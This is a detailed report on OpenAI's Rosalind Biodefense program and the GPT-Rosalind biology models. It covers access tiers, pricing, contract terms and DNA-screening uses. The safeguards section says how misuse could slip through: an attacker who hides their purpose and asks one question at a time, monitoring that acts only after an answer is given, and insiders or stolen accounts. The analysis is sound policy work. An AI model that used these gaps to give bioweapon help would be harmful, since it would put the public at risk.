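# OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense program, from its May 2026 launch to November 2026

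## What OpenAI announced, and when

OpenAI announced the Rosalind Biodefense program on May 29, 2026, in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Under the program, OpenAI pays for vetted outside developers to use GPT-Rosalind, its AI model for life-sciences research, to build defenses against natural epidemics and engineered pathogens. In the same post, the company offered access to the model to selected U.S. government bodies and allied partners with public-health or biodefense missions.

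OpenAI announced the program in a post dated May 29, 2026. The post is still online and is written in the present tense ("today we're announcing two new steps"), so a reader who finds it months later can easily mistake it for fresh news. A copy captured on November 16, 2026 still carries the May 29 date. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, also covered the launch for the trade magazine R&D World on May 29. On June 4, OpenAI followed up with an action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), which also places the announcement in May. No separate November announcement of the program or an expansion to it has come to light.

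The September 10 copy of OpenAI's post lacks a passage, present in another copy, about Fourth Eon Biosecurity, a developer of DNA-screening software. The difference probably arose in the copying rather than because Fourth Eon joined late, since *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*, The Decoder's short report on the launch, already names the company among the users.

Axios reported the news first. OpenAI said it had briefed the White House, according to *OpenAI launches biodefense program*, OODA Loop's summary of the Axios story. The company told Buntz on background that it had also briefed several federal agencies and was moving to bring in those that work on public health. OpenAI is the only source for these claims.

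Buntz considered the timing important. A little over a week earlier, President Trump had postponed an executive order that would have created a government review of the most powerful AI models before release. OpenAI was therefore setting its own terms for early government access just after the administration had put off setting terms for all developers. The administration had also asked Congress to cut $356 million from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, the health department's emergency office, though the proposed cuts excluded work on vaccines and drugs against biological threats.

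### GPT-Rosalind and the April release

OpenAI had released GPT-Rosalind six weeks earlier, on April 16, 2026, with the post *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). It named the model after Rosalind Franklin, the chemist whose work helped reveal the structure of DNA. GPT-Rosalind is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers, and OpenAI tuned it for chemistry, protein engineering and genomics. Scientists can use it to search the literature and specialized databases, interpret DNA or protein sequences, propose hypotheses, plan experiments and analyze the resulting data. Later models in the series have the same name.

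OpenAI's case for the model in April was about medicine. A new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years to get from the choice of a biological target to U.S. approval, and the company argued that better choices at the start improve every later stage. The uses it described did not include biodefense. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI also told reporters that the model would support expert judgment and laboratory validation, not replace them. Axios noted that no drug fully discovered or designed by AI had yet passed a phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval.

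Customers could use GPT-Rosalind through ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, or the API, the interface through which a developer's own software sends requests to a model. The API matters most for Rosalind Biodefense because the program makes API access free. At the same time, OpenAI released a companion plugin that connects models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. It made the plugin available to everyone and restricted access only to the model.

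It did so through what it calls trusted access, in which a company releases a model only to organizations whose identity, purpose and security it has reviewed. In April OpenAI asked for legitimate research with a clear public benefit, internal controls against misuse, and a secure setting in which only approved people could use the model. Yunyun Wang, who led the life-sciences product, told reporters the aim was to get as much use out of the model as possible while reducing the potential for misuse.

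### Why biology models are dual-use

The same abilities that make the model useful also create the potential for misuse. Biologists call knowledge or tools dual-use when they can be used both to protect people and to harm them. A researcher designing a vaccine may need to know which parts of a virus let it enter human cells, and the same knowledge could help somebody make a virus that enters them more easily. Advice on why a laboratory procedure keeps failing is as useful to someone making a poison as it is to a doctoral student. Developers often can't remove the harmful abilities without also removing the useful ones.

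In *Biosecurity Strategy*, an essay for the training organization BlueDot Impact, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) argue that this is getting worse because bioengineering is getting cheaper and AI models are getting better at biology. They put the cost of synthesizing a pathogen below $100,000, a figure that goes back to Canadian researchers who rebuilt an extinct poxvirus from mail-order DNA. Those researchers were professionals, though, and the price of materials is little evidence of what an untrained person could do. More interestingly, Scharfman and Strahle argue that AI assistance to an attacker can improve as fast as software does, while much of the defense is physical infrastructure, which improves more slowly.

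If they are right, giving defenders the same software helps only with the part of their work that software can speed up. OpenAI responded in May with a policy it calls "defensive acceleration," which aims to help the people who build protections benefit from new technology before attackers do. For the policy to work, defenders must use their access to build working protections, while the access controls keep the most useful help away from attackers.

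OpenAI rates how dangerous a model's abilities are under its Preparedness Framework. The policy covers "severe harm", by which the company means an event that kills or badly injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical.

A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give "novices", people with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help that enables them to create a *known* biological or chemical threat. The help must be counterfactual, meaning that it lets novices do more than they could have done with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline predates today's chatbots, OpenAI's model still counts as High even if a rival's chatbot gives equally good help in 2026. OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards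 that sufficiently reduce the risk, and it must protect the model against theft during development.

A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous *novel* threat, comparable to a new agent in the most dangerous class that U.S. health authorities recognize. It also reaches the threshold if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole cycle of engineering or synthesizing a regulated or novel threat without human intervention. OpenAI committed to halting further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In the entry for biology, it also committed to contributing to better public policy and pandemic preparedness. Rosalind Biodefense fits that second commitment, although OpenAI did not cite it when launching the program.

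OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, so it had been working under the stricter rules for almost a year when it announced Rosalind Biodefense. It first declared a model Critical in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, and that rating was for cybersecurity. The definitions of High and Critical may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had begun to revise the framework.

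### Countermeasures and DNA screening

Medical countermeasures, one of two kinds of defense that recur in the program, are vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests used against a biological threat. When the program launched, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda were facing an outbreak of Bundibugyo, a strain of Ebola with no licensed vaccine. The World Health Organization had declared it a public health emergency on May 17. Without a vaccine ready, someone has to find a promising candidate, test it and manufacture it while people are already falling ill. An AI model can plausibly help find candidates and analyze test results, but it cannot run a clinical trial.

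DNA synthesis screening works much earlier, before any pathogen exists. Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from specialized companies, and some buy benchtop machines that produce it on site. A company that screens compares each ordered sequence with sequences known to be dangerous, checks who the customer is, and holds back orders that raise concern. Screening is attractive because a great deal of biological engineering requires synthesized DNA.

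Screening has gaps, however. It began in the United States as a voluntary industry practice, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026), a policy brief, traces its slow move toward executive and legislative action. In August 2026 Hopkins was still recommending ways to make the requirements enforceable. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio, aims for more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. It also calls for enough secrecy about individual providers that an attacker cannot tell which one might let an order through, and for DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate buyers to get.

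AI makes it harder to screen DNA by matching it against a list of known dangerous sequences. The list catches copies and near copies, but a design tool could propose a sequence that does the same job and looks quite different. Some developers are therefore working on function-based screening, which is meant to predict what a piece of DNA would do. Fourth Eon, one of the first participants in Rosalind Biodefense, is among them.

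### The two steps in the May post

The Rosalind Biodefense program itself is for people who build tools. OpenAI promises them sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind and "launch support", which it does not explain. *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, the application page, describes the sponsorship as free API use. Teams can apply with a finished tool that would benefit from the model or with a plan for a new one.

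The other step, the government pathway, gives selected U.S. government and allied partners access to the model for their own work if they have approved public-health or biodefense missions. OpenAI does not define "allied" or promise to pay for this access. It ends the post by inviting readers either to "request access" or to "apply for sponsorship", which it treats as separate requests. The Decoder obscures this distinction in its headline, which describes OpenAI as giving the model away "to help governments prepare for the next pandemic". OpenAI's post also obscures it by including, under the government heading, the company's work with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which is an international vaccine coalition, not a government.

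OpenAI gives a separate list of work for each step, and they overlap only in part.

| Kind of work | What it involves | Listed for developers | Listed for governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemiological modeling | Simulating how a disease spreads | Yes | No |
| Early detection and warning | Spotting an outbreak from early signals | Yes | Yes |
| Screening | Checking DNA orders, for example | Yes | No |
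| Non-pharmaceutical interventions | Measures other than drugs and vaccines, such as masks or cleaner indoor air | Yes | No |
| Outbreak response planning | Deciding in advance who does what | No | Yes |
| Diagnostics | Tests that identify an infection | Not separately | Yes |
| Medical countermeasures | Developing vaccines, drugs and tests | Yes | Yes |
| General preparedness | Getting ready before a threat appears | Yes | Yes |

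The blanks probably don't matter much. OpenAI ends the developers' list with "other public-health-relevant capabilities" and offers the governments' list as examples, so a health ministry's request to model an epidemic is unlikely to fall outside the program's scope.

OpenAI is looking for projects in these fields where AI can improve the speed, quality or scale of the research. It mentions literature synthesis, help with protocols, model-building, simulation, decision support, scientific communication, and data harmonization (bringing data from different sources into one format). For example, a team that models epidemics might use GPT-Rosalind to collect estimates of how fast a virus spreads, reconcile case counts from several countries, write the simulation code and draft a summary for health officials. Most of this is ordinary research work, but OpenAI is betting that there is a lot of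 it and that it slows defenders down.

The announcement shows what OpenAI offered and whom it had lined up, but the partners spoke mostly of what they were about to try. Fourth Eon was "excited to test" the model, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a research center that had joined through the government pathway, "intends to integrate" it into a system for engineering proteins. OpenAI named no federal public-health agency as a user, which fits with Buntz's report that the company was still bringing such agencies in. It did not say how many places there were or how much the sponsorship was worth.

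### What "expanding" meant

OpenAI said it was "launching" Rosalind Biodefense and "expanding" trusted access to GPT-Rosalind. The expansion allowed more organizations to apply to use the model.

In April, OpenAI had released GPT-Rosalind as a research preview (an early version on limited release) only to qualified business customers in the United States. The first users it named were the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, a research institute. Foreign universities and small nonprofits without enterprise contracts were not eligible. In its May post, OpenAI extended access to government bodies and allied partners, and opened the sponsored program to qualified applicants worldwide.

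Before the May launch, OpenAI was already working with Los Alamos National Laboratory on protein and catalyst design. Buntz also lists deployments at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories and a $200 million pilot for the Defense Department. The May launch gave such institutions a way to get access to one specific model for biodefense work.

OpenAI widened access again later in the year and announced those changes under other titles. It updated the model in June with *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* and made it available to eligible organizations worldwide on September 11. On October 15 it added a plan for university laboratories in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, and on October 30 it published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), a report on a newer model's tests and safeguards. Both the program's model and its access rules had therefore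 changed between the May text and the November copy.

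## What changed between May and November 2026

In the six months after the launch, OpenAI released two new GPT-Rosalind models, opened access to organizations around the world, started charging for use and divided access into two tiers. It presented these as changes to GPT-Rosalind in general, not to Rosalind Biodefense, so they affected the program's participants only because those participants used the model.

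| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Bearing on Rosalind Biodefense |
|---|---|---|
| June 3 | Released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and opened access worldwide | A newer model, with no new terms for the program |
| June 4 | Published its biodefense action plan | Policy proposals only |
| September 11 | Ended the research preview | None stated |
| October 5 | Began charging published prices | Gave free use a cash value |
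| October 15 | Launched the Rosalind Academic Plan | A separate offer for U.S. university laboratories |
| October 20 | Announced that it had bought Orchestra Bio | None stated |
| October 30 | Published the system card for GPT-Rosalind-6 | A newer model, but only with separate approval |
| November 16 | Expanded free ChatGPT for researchers | None, since GPT-Rosalind is not included |

The split into tiers is missing from the table because OpenAI gives no date for it. The company describes the tiers on a help page, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, which also covers the October 30 model.

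### A new model five days after the launch

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on June 3. It had trained the model further from GPT-5.5, its general-purpose flagship at the time, and the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the two as comparable outside biology. The partners who spoke at the May launch had therefore been planning for a model that would soon be out of date. They probably lost nothing, since OpenAI offered the update to eligible organizations and included government partners among its intended users.

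In its post on the update, OpenAI mentioned Rosalind Biodefense once, near the end, as one way it hoped to get advanced biology models to defenders. It added no money, places or rules to the program. It featured a new customer, the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk.

The same update brought a second free plugin, for analyzing the output of DNA and RNA sequencing machines. In biodefense, public-health laboratories use sequencing to identify new pathogens and track their mutations. But the ready-made procedures listed in Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026) are for measuring gene activity in cells and finding tumor DNA in blood. A team that wanted to look for viruses in wastewater would still have had to build its own procedure.

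On June 3, OpenAI also opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organizations worldwide, for the first time according to Tech Times. OpenAI had invited qualified applicants from any country to Rosalind Biodefense on May 29, so for five days a foreign organization could get the model only by applying to build a biodefense tool or by qualifying as an allied partner. From June 3 it could also apply in the ordinary way, for drug research or any other use that met the conditions. OpenAI began offering its own workspace to qualified organizations without an Enterprise account, which removed an obstacle for small institutes.

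Worldwide access was still selective. In a July copy of its general application form, *Request access*, OpenAI called the preview "a limited release" and warned applicants that it might not be able to admit them yet.

### The end of the preview and the first prices

On September 11, OpenAI again announced worldwide availability in notes at the top of its April and June posts, though foreign organizations had been eligible since June. The new information was that the model was leaving its research preview and that OpenAI would charge published prices from October 5. The company also promised that all eligible organizations would continue to get the latest Rosalind models as it released them.

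Prices matter for Rosalind Biodefense because free use is the program's main benefit. During the preview, drug companies with approved access also used the model for free. IT Brief New Zealand reported at the April launch that using the model would not consume a customer's existing credits or tokens (the small chunks of text by which AI companies usually meter use), as long as the customer did not abuse the arrangement.

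From May 29 to October 5, sponsorship saved a developer little or no money on the model itself. It was still useful because it gave small teams access when OpenAI was otherwise dealing mostly with large customers, promised launch support, and included use of the API.

From October 5, sponsorship also saved a team whatever it would otherwise have paid to use GPT-Rosalind. The amount depends heavily on the project. A group reviewing the literature on masks might run the model a few hundred times and then stop. Free use is worth far more to a company that screens every incoming DNA order with the model, because its bill would grow with its business and continue for as long as it screened orders.

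It is also riskier for the screening company to rely on. In the program's application form, OpenAI offers free API use without stating how much or for how long. It asks applicants for a budget that shows what they could do "with different levels of funding", which suggests that it decides the amount for each project. While the model was free for everyone, a developer whose sponsorship ended could hope to keep using it as an ordinary approved user. After October 5, that developer would have to pay for the model or rebuild the tool around another one.

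GPT-5.5 might not be cheaper than GPT-Rosalind. On OpenAI's genomics test, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 used 31% fewer tokens than GPT-5.5. If that held for real work, GPT-Rosalind would cost less for the same job unless its price per token was more than about 45% higher. On laboratory protocols it used only 5.3% fewer tokens, so a price about 6% higher would cancel the saving. A genomics team that lost its sponsorship would therefore have a stronger financial reason to stay with GPT-Rosalind than a team that mostly wanted help with laboratory work.

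All of this assumes that sponsored use stayed free after October 5. OpenAI has not announced a change, but its promise of free use appears in a copy of the application form from June, when nobody was paying. The help page refers institutional customers to the price lists and their own agreements, and does not mention Rosalind Biodefense.

### The Academic Plan

On October 15, ten days after prices took effect, OpenAI introduced the Rosalind Academic Plan, which gives eligible laboratories at U.S. universities sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind. Laboratories apply individually, through their head or a designated lead. Some American researchers already had the model through their universities, including Washington University in St. Louis. The university's technology office, WashU IT, had arranged a beta workspace for its research community.

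OpenAI pays for both the Academic Plan and Rosalind Biodefense, and academics can apply to both. The Academic Plan provides free seats, which are accounts that laboratory members use to work with the model themselves, but it excludes API access and API credits. Rosalind Biodefense provides free API use, and its applicants must propose a defensive project.

A university group that studies how flu spreads, for example, can use the Academic Plan for help reading papers and analyzing data, without presenting the work as biodefense. The plan doesn't cover building a forecasting tool that calls the model automatically whenever new case counts arrive. For that, the group should apply to Rosalind Biodefense. A group outside the United States can either apply to Rosalind Biodefense or pay for ordinary access, but can't use the Academic Plan.

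The plan did not change the biodefense program's terms. It may have reduced applications to the program by giving American academics another option for general research use, but OpenAI has not published application numbers for either.

Five days later OpenAI announced that it had bought Orchestra Bio, whose software helps drug companies coordinate the teams and contractors involved in developing a medicine. OpenAI said it would combine Orchestra with Rosalind, by then its brand for both life-sciences models and tools. Vaccine developers have the same coordination problem, so the software might eventually be useful for medical countermeasures. OpenAI presented the purchase as a service to the drug industry.

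### GPT-Rosalind-6 and the two tiers

OpenAI published the system card for its next model on October 30. The model is called GPT-Rosalind-6 in the system card, GPT-6 Rosalind Research in the product, and "gpt-6-rosalind" in the code developers write to call it.

GPT-Rosalind-6 went to fewer organizations than the June update, which had gone to eligible organizations generally. On its help page, OpenAI restricts the new model to "a limited set" of organizations approved for the Research tier, which is for work at the frontier of biology. Organizations in the Discovery tier, which is for everyday tasks such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, stay on the 5.5 model with stricter monitoring. They have to pass another review before they can move up to the Research tier.

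This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise seven weeks earlier, in September, that all eligible organizations would get the latest models. The two are consistent only if "eligible" now means eligible for a particular tier. An organization that expected an automatic upgrade because of the September note would have been disappointed.

Organizations in the Research tier did not all get the model at once. In Enterprise workspaces, OpenAI left it off by default for the first two weeks while administrators decided which approved users should have it. If that period began with the system card on October 30, it ended on November 13. The model works in Codex and in the workspace's Work section, but not in the ordinary chat tab. Customers with Research approval can keep using the 5.5 model for work already under way.

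OpenAI charges the existing 5.5 rates for Discovery but different rates for the new model, GPT-Rosalind-6, so the value of a sponsorship now depends partly on which model it covers. In the May post, OpenAI promised developers "GPT-Rosalind" without naming a version, which was unambiguous when there was only one current model.

OpenAI's marketing lagged behind its models. A December copy of its product page, *Rosalind*, advertises a 53.7% increase in "performance per token" on the genomics test. That is almost exactly the difference between GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-5.5 based on the scores and token counts OpenAI published in June, though it looks like a result for the newest model. The page's figures for chemistry and laboratory work also match the June results, so they don't give developers a reason to upgrade to GPT-Rosalind-6.

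### The launch post and November

The model changed over the summer, but the June and September copies of OpenAI's launch post differ only in the entry on Fourth Eon.

The wording around that entry also suggests a fault in the copying. In both copies, OpenAI introduces "a first set of organizations" whose work runs from prevention to medical countermeasures, but the June copy then lists only one company and the September copy lists none. The live page probably displayed several organizations in a slider or similar element, of which the June copy captured only one. Other early participants may therefore be missing from both copies.

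The September copy of this post dates from September 10, the day before OpenAI ended the preview, so it can't show whether OpenAI later added the same update note it added to the April and June posts.

On November 16, OpenAI announced an expansion of a different program. In *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, it offered free ChatGPT to up to 200,000 researchers worldwide, starting with 50,000 grants open to applications from November 23. Each grant covers ChatGPT Plus, a standard paid subscription, for one researcher and up to two collaborators. The grants do not include GPT-Rosalind, for which every subscriber needs separate approval from OpenAI. A biologist who received a grant could use OpenAI's general models for defensive research, like any other subscriber, but would not have joined Rosalind Biodefense.

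No new Rosalind model seems to have appeared in November. GPT-Rosalind-6 was still the latest Rosalind entry in a November 24 copy of *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of system cards.

The program was still running. OpenAI's December product page describes it as supporting "trusted developers and public-health teams" and lists its focus as early detection, preparedness, diagnostics, response and medical countermeasures. The May post listed the same areas for governments. The December page omits epidemic modeling, screening and measures such as masks, which the May post listed for developers. OpenAI may have narrowed the program, but a two-sentence summary on a marketing page is weak evidence of that. More likely, somebody condensed the May post and merged its two lists.

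### What the changes meant for three kinds of user

Sponsored developers probably benefited most over the summer, because the better model arrived in June without any new conditions that OpenAI made public. They probably also had the most to check in the autumn, because a developer with API access to an older version cannot assume that the same approval covers GPT-Rosalind-6. This could matter for a company like Fourth Eon, because a stronger model might help most with problems like judging what an unfamiliar DNA sequence would do.

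By late 2026, OpenAI allowed API use of GPT-Rosalind for internal research tools but not for customer-facing products. This is a difficulty for Rosalind Biodefense, which exists to help people build tools that others will use. OpenAI may well make exceptions for sponsored developers, and a screening company could perhaps run the model internally and send its customers only the results. But a developer who planned a public product in May would need written confirmation from OpenAI that it is allowed.

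For U.S. government laboratories, the most important date was probably October 5, when the preview ended. OpenAI's May offer to them did not include free use, so a laboratory without sponsorship or a special agreement would then have to pay like any other institution. National laboratories have large budgets, so the cost is unlikely to stop them, but it could slow down a small team that had been experimenting informally and now needed someone to approve the spending.

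Lawrence Livermore's work on designing countermeasures and the Johns Hopkins laboratory's protein engineering seem closer to the Research tier than to the Discovery tier, though OpenAI has not published which tier either laboratory is in. A laboratory that spends months connecting a model to its own simulations has good reason not to switch models halfway through, so it may value the option of staying on the 5.5 model more than early access to GPT-Rosalind-6. OpenAI does not offer GPT-Rosalind through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, so a laboratory that gets its models that way has to make a separate arrangement.

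Foreign public-health bodies gained the most in eligibility from the ordinary route that opened in June, especially those in countries that may not count as allied. A public laboratory in Uganda that wanted to analyze Ebola samples during the summer's outbreak would not have had to settle whether Uganda was an ally, but it would have had to show that its research was legitimate and its systems secure. That may be harder for a laboratory in the middle of an epidemic than for a drug company.

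But from October the same laboratory would have to pay for ordinary access, and the Academic Plan would not cover it or any university it worked with in its own country. Rosalind Biodefense was the only sponsored route to GPT-Rosalind that OpenAI had expressly opened to applicants from every country, so it became more important to poorer public-health bodies even though OpenAI had not changed the program's terms. To use it, though, they need a project to build and people who can work with an API. A ministry that only wants to let its epidemiologists ask the model questions has to pay for access or persuade OpenAI to make a special arrangement.

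## Who gets access and on what terms

To use GPT-Rosalind for free, a developer must convince OpenAI that its project is worth sponsoring and that it can keep the model from people who might misuse it. The Rosalind Biodefense application form covers both. OpenAI's general rules for GPT-Rosalind, which also apply to drug companies, contain most of the detail on security and permitted use.

### The application form

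OpenAI invites universities, nonprofits, government-affiliated groups, small and midsized companies and "other qualified research teams" to apply. Large companies are not listed, though a large vaccine maker could try to qualify as a research team.

Applicants have to explain the problem, why AI would help with it, what they will build or study, and what success would look like. They also have to describe who is taking part, when and where the work will happen, and what they could do with different amounts of support. The form has 15 boxes for longer answers of up to 2,500 characters each, so a team that filled them all would write about 6,000 words. Six boxes are about the project, six cover responsible use, security and the team's readiness, and three are about the support the team wants.

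OpenAI wants every project to be "licensed or distributed for maximal public benefit and sharing" and gives priority to applicants with a clear plan for this. It doesn't require open-source code or a free product, so a company could presumably charge for its tool while publishing its methods. Full openness would sometimes be a mistake. If a DNA-screening company published the dangerous sequences its software missed, attackers would know which ones to order. A sensible plan would share the method and overall results but keep those sequences private.

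OpenAI reviews proposals as they arrive and contacts applicants who qualify. It says it receives too many applications to give detailed feedback on rejected proposals. A rejected team can submit a full revised proposal, marked as a revision, but it may not know whether the problem was its scientific plan, its security setup or something else.

### Checks on the organization

The GPT-Rosalind-5.5 system card keeps the conditions OpenAI set in April and adds that applicants need a credible use for the model. Applicants outside government also go through business verification and "compliance-screening checks". OpenAI doesn't define these checks, but companies usually use the term for searches of sanctions lists and similar records. The purpose is to confirm that applicants are who they claim to be and keep out anyone OpenAI could not hold to account.

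The general application form for GPT-Rosalind, in a copy from July, lists more specific requirements. OpenAI requires the organization to have a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person responsible for safety. The organization must give access only to people with a defined need, limit that access to what they need, and remove it promptly when the need ends. Whoever submits the form then has to pass a government ID check and provide basic information about the business.

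A large drug company already has most of this, but a startup with four employees may not, and its controls against insider threats would consist largely of the founders monitoring each other. OpenAI has not published a lighter standard for small teams. Sponsorship pays for their use of the model but not for the security staff they might need to qualify.

According to OpenAI, the ordinary procedure by late November was for an authorized member of the organization to apply, complete the verification and describe the intended use. If OpenAI approved the application, a verified owner or administrator had to accept the terms, acknowledge the prices and authorize activation. API access, which sponsored developers needed, required separate approval.

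OpenAI doesn't say whether the biodefense application form replaces the ordinary one or whether a successful applicant must complete both. The checks in the system card cover every applicant outside government, so a sponsored team should expect to go through them either way.

### The government pathway

Government bodies get access through a separate route, which OpenAI announced in May. OpenAI's system card lists biosafety work and biological threat assessment among the approved uses. Threat assessment is probably the most sensitive of these uses, because an agency that wants to know how dangerous an engineered virus could be has to consider how someone would make it.

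OpenAI limits its business verification to non-government applicants, which makes sense because a health ministry has no company registration to check. But it has not published how it verifies government applicants. An official-looking email address is weak proof that a ministry's leadership supports a request, and in some countries the ministry itself may misuse the access. OpenAI also doesn't explain who has to approve the work. OpenAI could approve each use, or the agency's own government could need to have authorized the mission.

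OpenAI offers "government and public-health teams" a separate way to request access but lists no criteria, according to a June copy of its product page. A U.S. national laboratory that already works with OpenAI can ask its contact there, but a regional health department abroad would have to apply to find out whether it is eligible.

Approved government users seem to have the same duties as companies. OpenAI requires all approved customers to restrict the model to authorized people and guard against insider threats, with no exception for governments.

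### Contract terms and the power to cut off access

During the preview, OpenAI required approved organizations to accept its services terms for the research beta. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, a contract from a related program for organizations that want to use its general-purpose models for biology, gives a better idea of what such terms can involve. The contract does not cover GPT-Rosalind, but OpenAI is unlikely to set looser terms for the model it considers most capable in biology.

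Under that contract, a customer may use the models only for the kinds of research described in its approved application. It must tell OpenAI if anything important in the application changes. Failing to do so, or giving false information, is a material breach. The customer must also report any suspected misuse of its access or unauthorized entry within 24 hours.

OpenAI can suspend or end a customer's access "in its sole discretion", without a refund, or demand more documents before it lets the customer continue. If a customer breaks the terms and a third party makes a claim as a result, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs. Government bodies are exempt where the law prevents them from agreeing to this. OpenAI can also change the terms by posting a new version, and a customer who keeps using the service accepts the changes.

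OpenAI reserves the right to add monitoring to a customer's use of GPT-Rosalind, ask the customer for information, require it to fix a security problem, or narrow or revoke its access. Signs of weapons work or a break-in could prompt OpenAI to act. OpenAI also watches for lapses in a customer's access controls and for material changes in how it uses the model or who its users are. A small company could run into trouble as it grew if it moved into a new line of work or gave a new group of people access without telling OpenAI.

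OpenAI does not promise to give notice or try milder measures before it cuts a customer off. It might need to shut down a stolen account within minutes. That speed would be harder to justify in a dispute about whether a new project fell within the approved use, and a public-health team could lose a tool in the middle of an outbreak.

### What the model refuses

For its general models, OpenAI relies much more on limiting answers. It trains them to explain dual-use topics such as virology at a high level and to withhold the detailed steps a novice would need, according to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. Separate software monitors for suspicious biological activity and blocks responses that look unsafe. It can also trigger a human review.

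SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes two approaches among AI developers. Some have their models refuse whenever in doubt, which frustrates clinicians, students and researchers. Others have their models refuse very little, which may give dangerous knowledge to anyone who asks. OpenAI has GPT-Rosalind refuse less often and tries to compensate by controlling who can use it.

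OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, unlike GPT-5.5. It also trained the model to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. For example, the model should help a virologist understand in detail why a virus grows poorly in cultured cells, but refuse to tell someone how to spread it through a crowd.

Most of the work toward a biological weapon would look like ordinary virology. An attacker who hid their purpose and asked one technical question at a time might never make a request the model recognized as malicious. The model also cannot independently check what a user will do in the laboratory. OpenAI therefore treats customer vetting, rather than the model's refusals, as the "primary safeguard".

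OpenAI also did not give GPT-Rosalind-5.5 the automated monitors that block potentially unsafe answers from its general models in real time. It still monitors the model's use with automated classifiers, account signals, information from customers and, "where available", review by specialists, but these can catch misuse only after the model has answered. OpenAI could then close the account, which might stop a long project that still needed the model's help, but would be too late if an answer had already supplied the information the user was missing.

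OpenAI does not say why it left out real-time blocking. A likely reason is that a filter strict enough to catch dangerous answers would also interrupt a lot of the vaccine and countermeasure research the model is meant for. OpenAI acknowledges that some legitimate research needs a reviewer to look at its context. Its Safety Advisory Group approved the release plan and found that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

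The arrangement depends on the approved organizations' own security. OpenAI can check that a university is real and does useful research, but it can't check the intentions of every postdoc with a login. A disloyal employee or someone with a stolen password would get past this vetting, the primary safeguard, leaving only the model's refusals and later monitoring. This is why OpenAI puts so much emphasis on insider controls, and why it matters whether customers maintain them.

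It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI changed this approach for GPT-Rosalind-6. The October system card still lists "Trust-based access" first among the safeguards, but it replaces the June card's next section, on "model-level boundaries", with one called "Model behavior and system safeguards". AI companies often use "system safeguards" to mean filters and monitors outside the model, so OpenAI may have added some. The new heading alone does not show that any of them blocks answers in real time.

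### Research and Discovery

OpenAI had begun to separate its customers into two tiers by the autumn. The Discovery model had appeared on its price list by October 10, according to *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. OpenAI describes the model on its help page as the existing 5.5 model with tighter safeguards, though the name led to speculation that it had been built especially for drug discovery.

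| | Research tier | Discovery tier |
|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Biology at the frontier | Reviewing literature, analyzing data, writing code, interpreting protocols, planning experiments |
| Models | GPT-Rosalind-6 and the Research version of 5.5 | A separate version of 5.5 |
| Safeguards | Research-specific, with less strict monitoring | Discovery-specific, with stricter monitoring |
| Listed price of the 5.5 model per million tokens | $5 for input, $25 for output | The same |
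| Moving to the other tier | Not described | Needs further review and approval |

The two versions of the 5.5 model cost the same, so OpenAI is evidently using the tiers to control how much biological help each organization gets, not to sell a cheaper product to customers with less money. Discovery lets OpenAI admit organizations it trusts with everyday research but not with its strongest biology model.

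OpenAI decides which tier an organization qualifies for after reviewing its application. It has not published what an applicant must show to get Research approval, or explained what Discovery's stricter monitoring involves. It also does not assign sponsored biodefense developers to either tier. A team modeling the spread of flu could probably do all its work in Discovery, while a team trying to predict whether an unfamiliar protein is toxic might need Research and would have to prove more to get approved.

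### How a DNA-screening company might apply

Suppose a company with eight employees sells screening software to DNA manufacturers. The software compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and gives a clear answer in most cases. The company wants GPT-Rosalind to examine the remaining orders, predict what the DNA would do, and write a short assessment for a human reviewer.

The company should start with the Rosalind Biodefense form, since it wants free API use. It can explain that matching orders against a list misses disguised sequences. To define success, it might propose a test with a mixture of harmless and disguised dangerous sequences, and compare the results with those of its current software. A low rate of false alarms would also matter, because manufacturers will not keep paying for software that often delays harmless orders.

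At the prices reported by 华尔街见闻, an assessment that used 20,000 tokens of input and 4,000 of output would cost the company about 20 cents. Checking 2,000 unclear orders a month would cost $400, and checking all 100,000 orders would cost $20,000. The real figures could be several times higher if the model reasoned at length or consulted databases. Still, the company could offer OpenAI both a modest and an ambitious version of the project.

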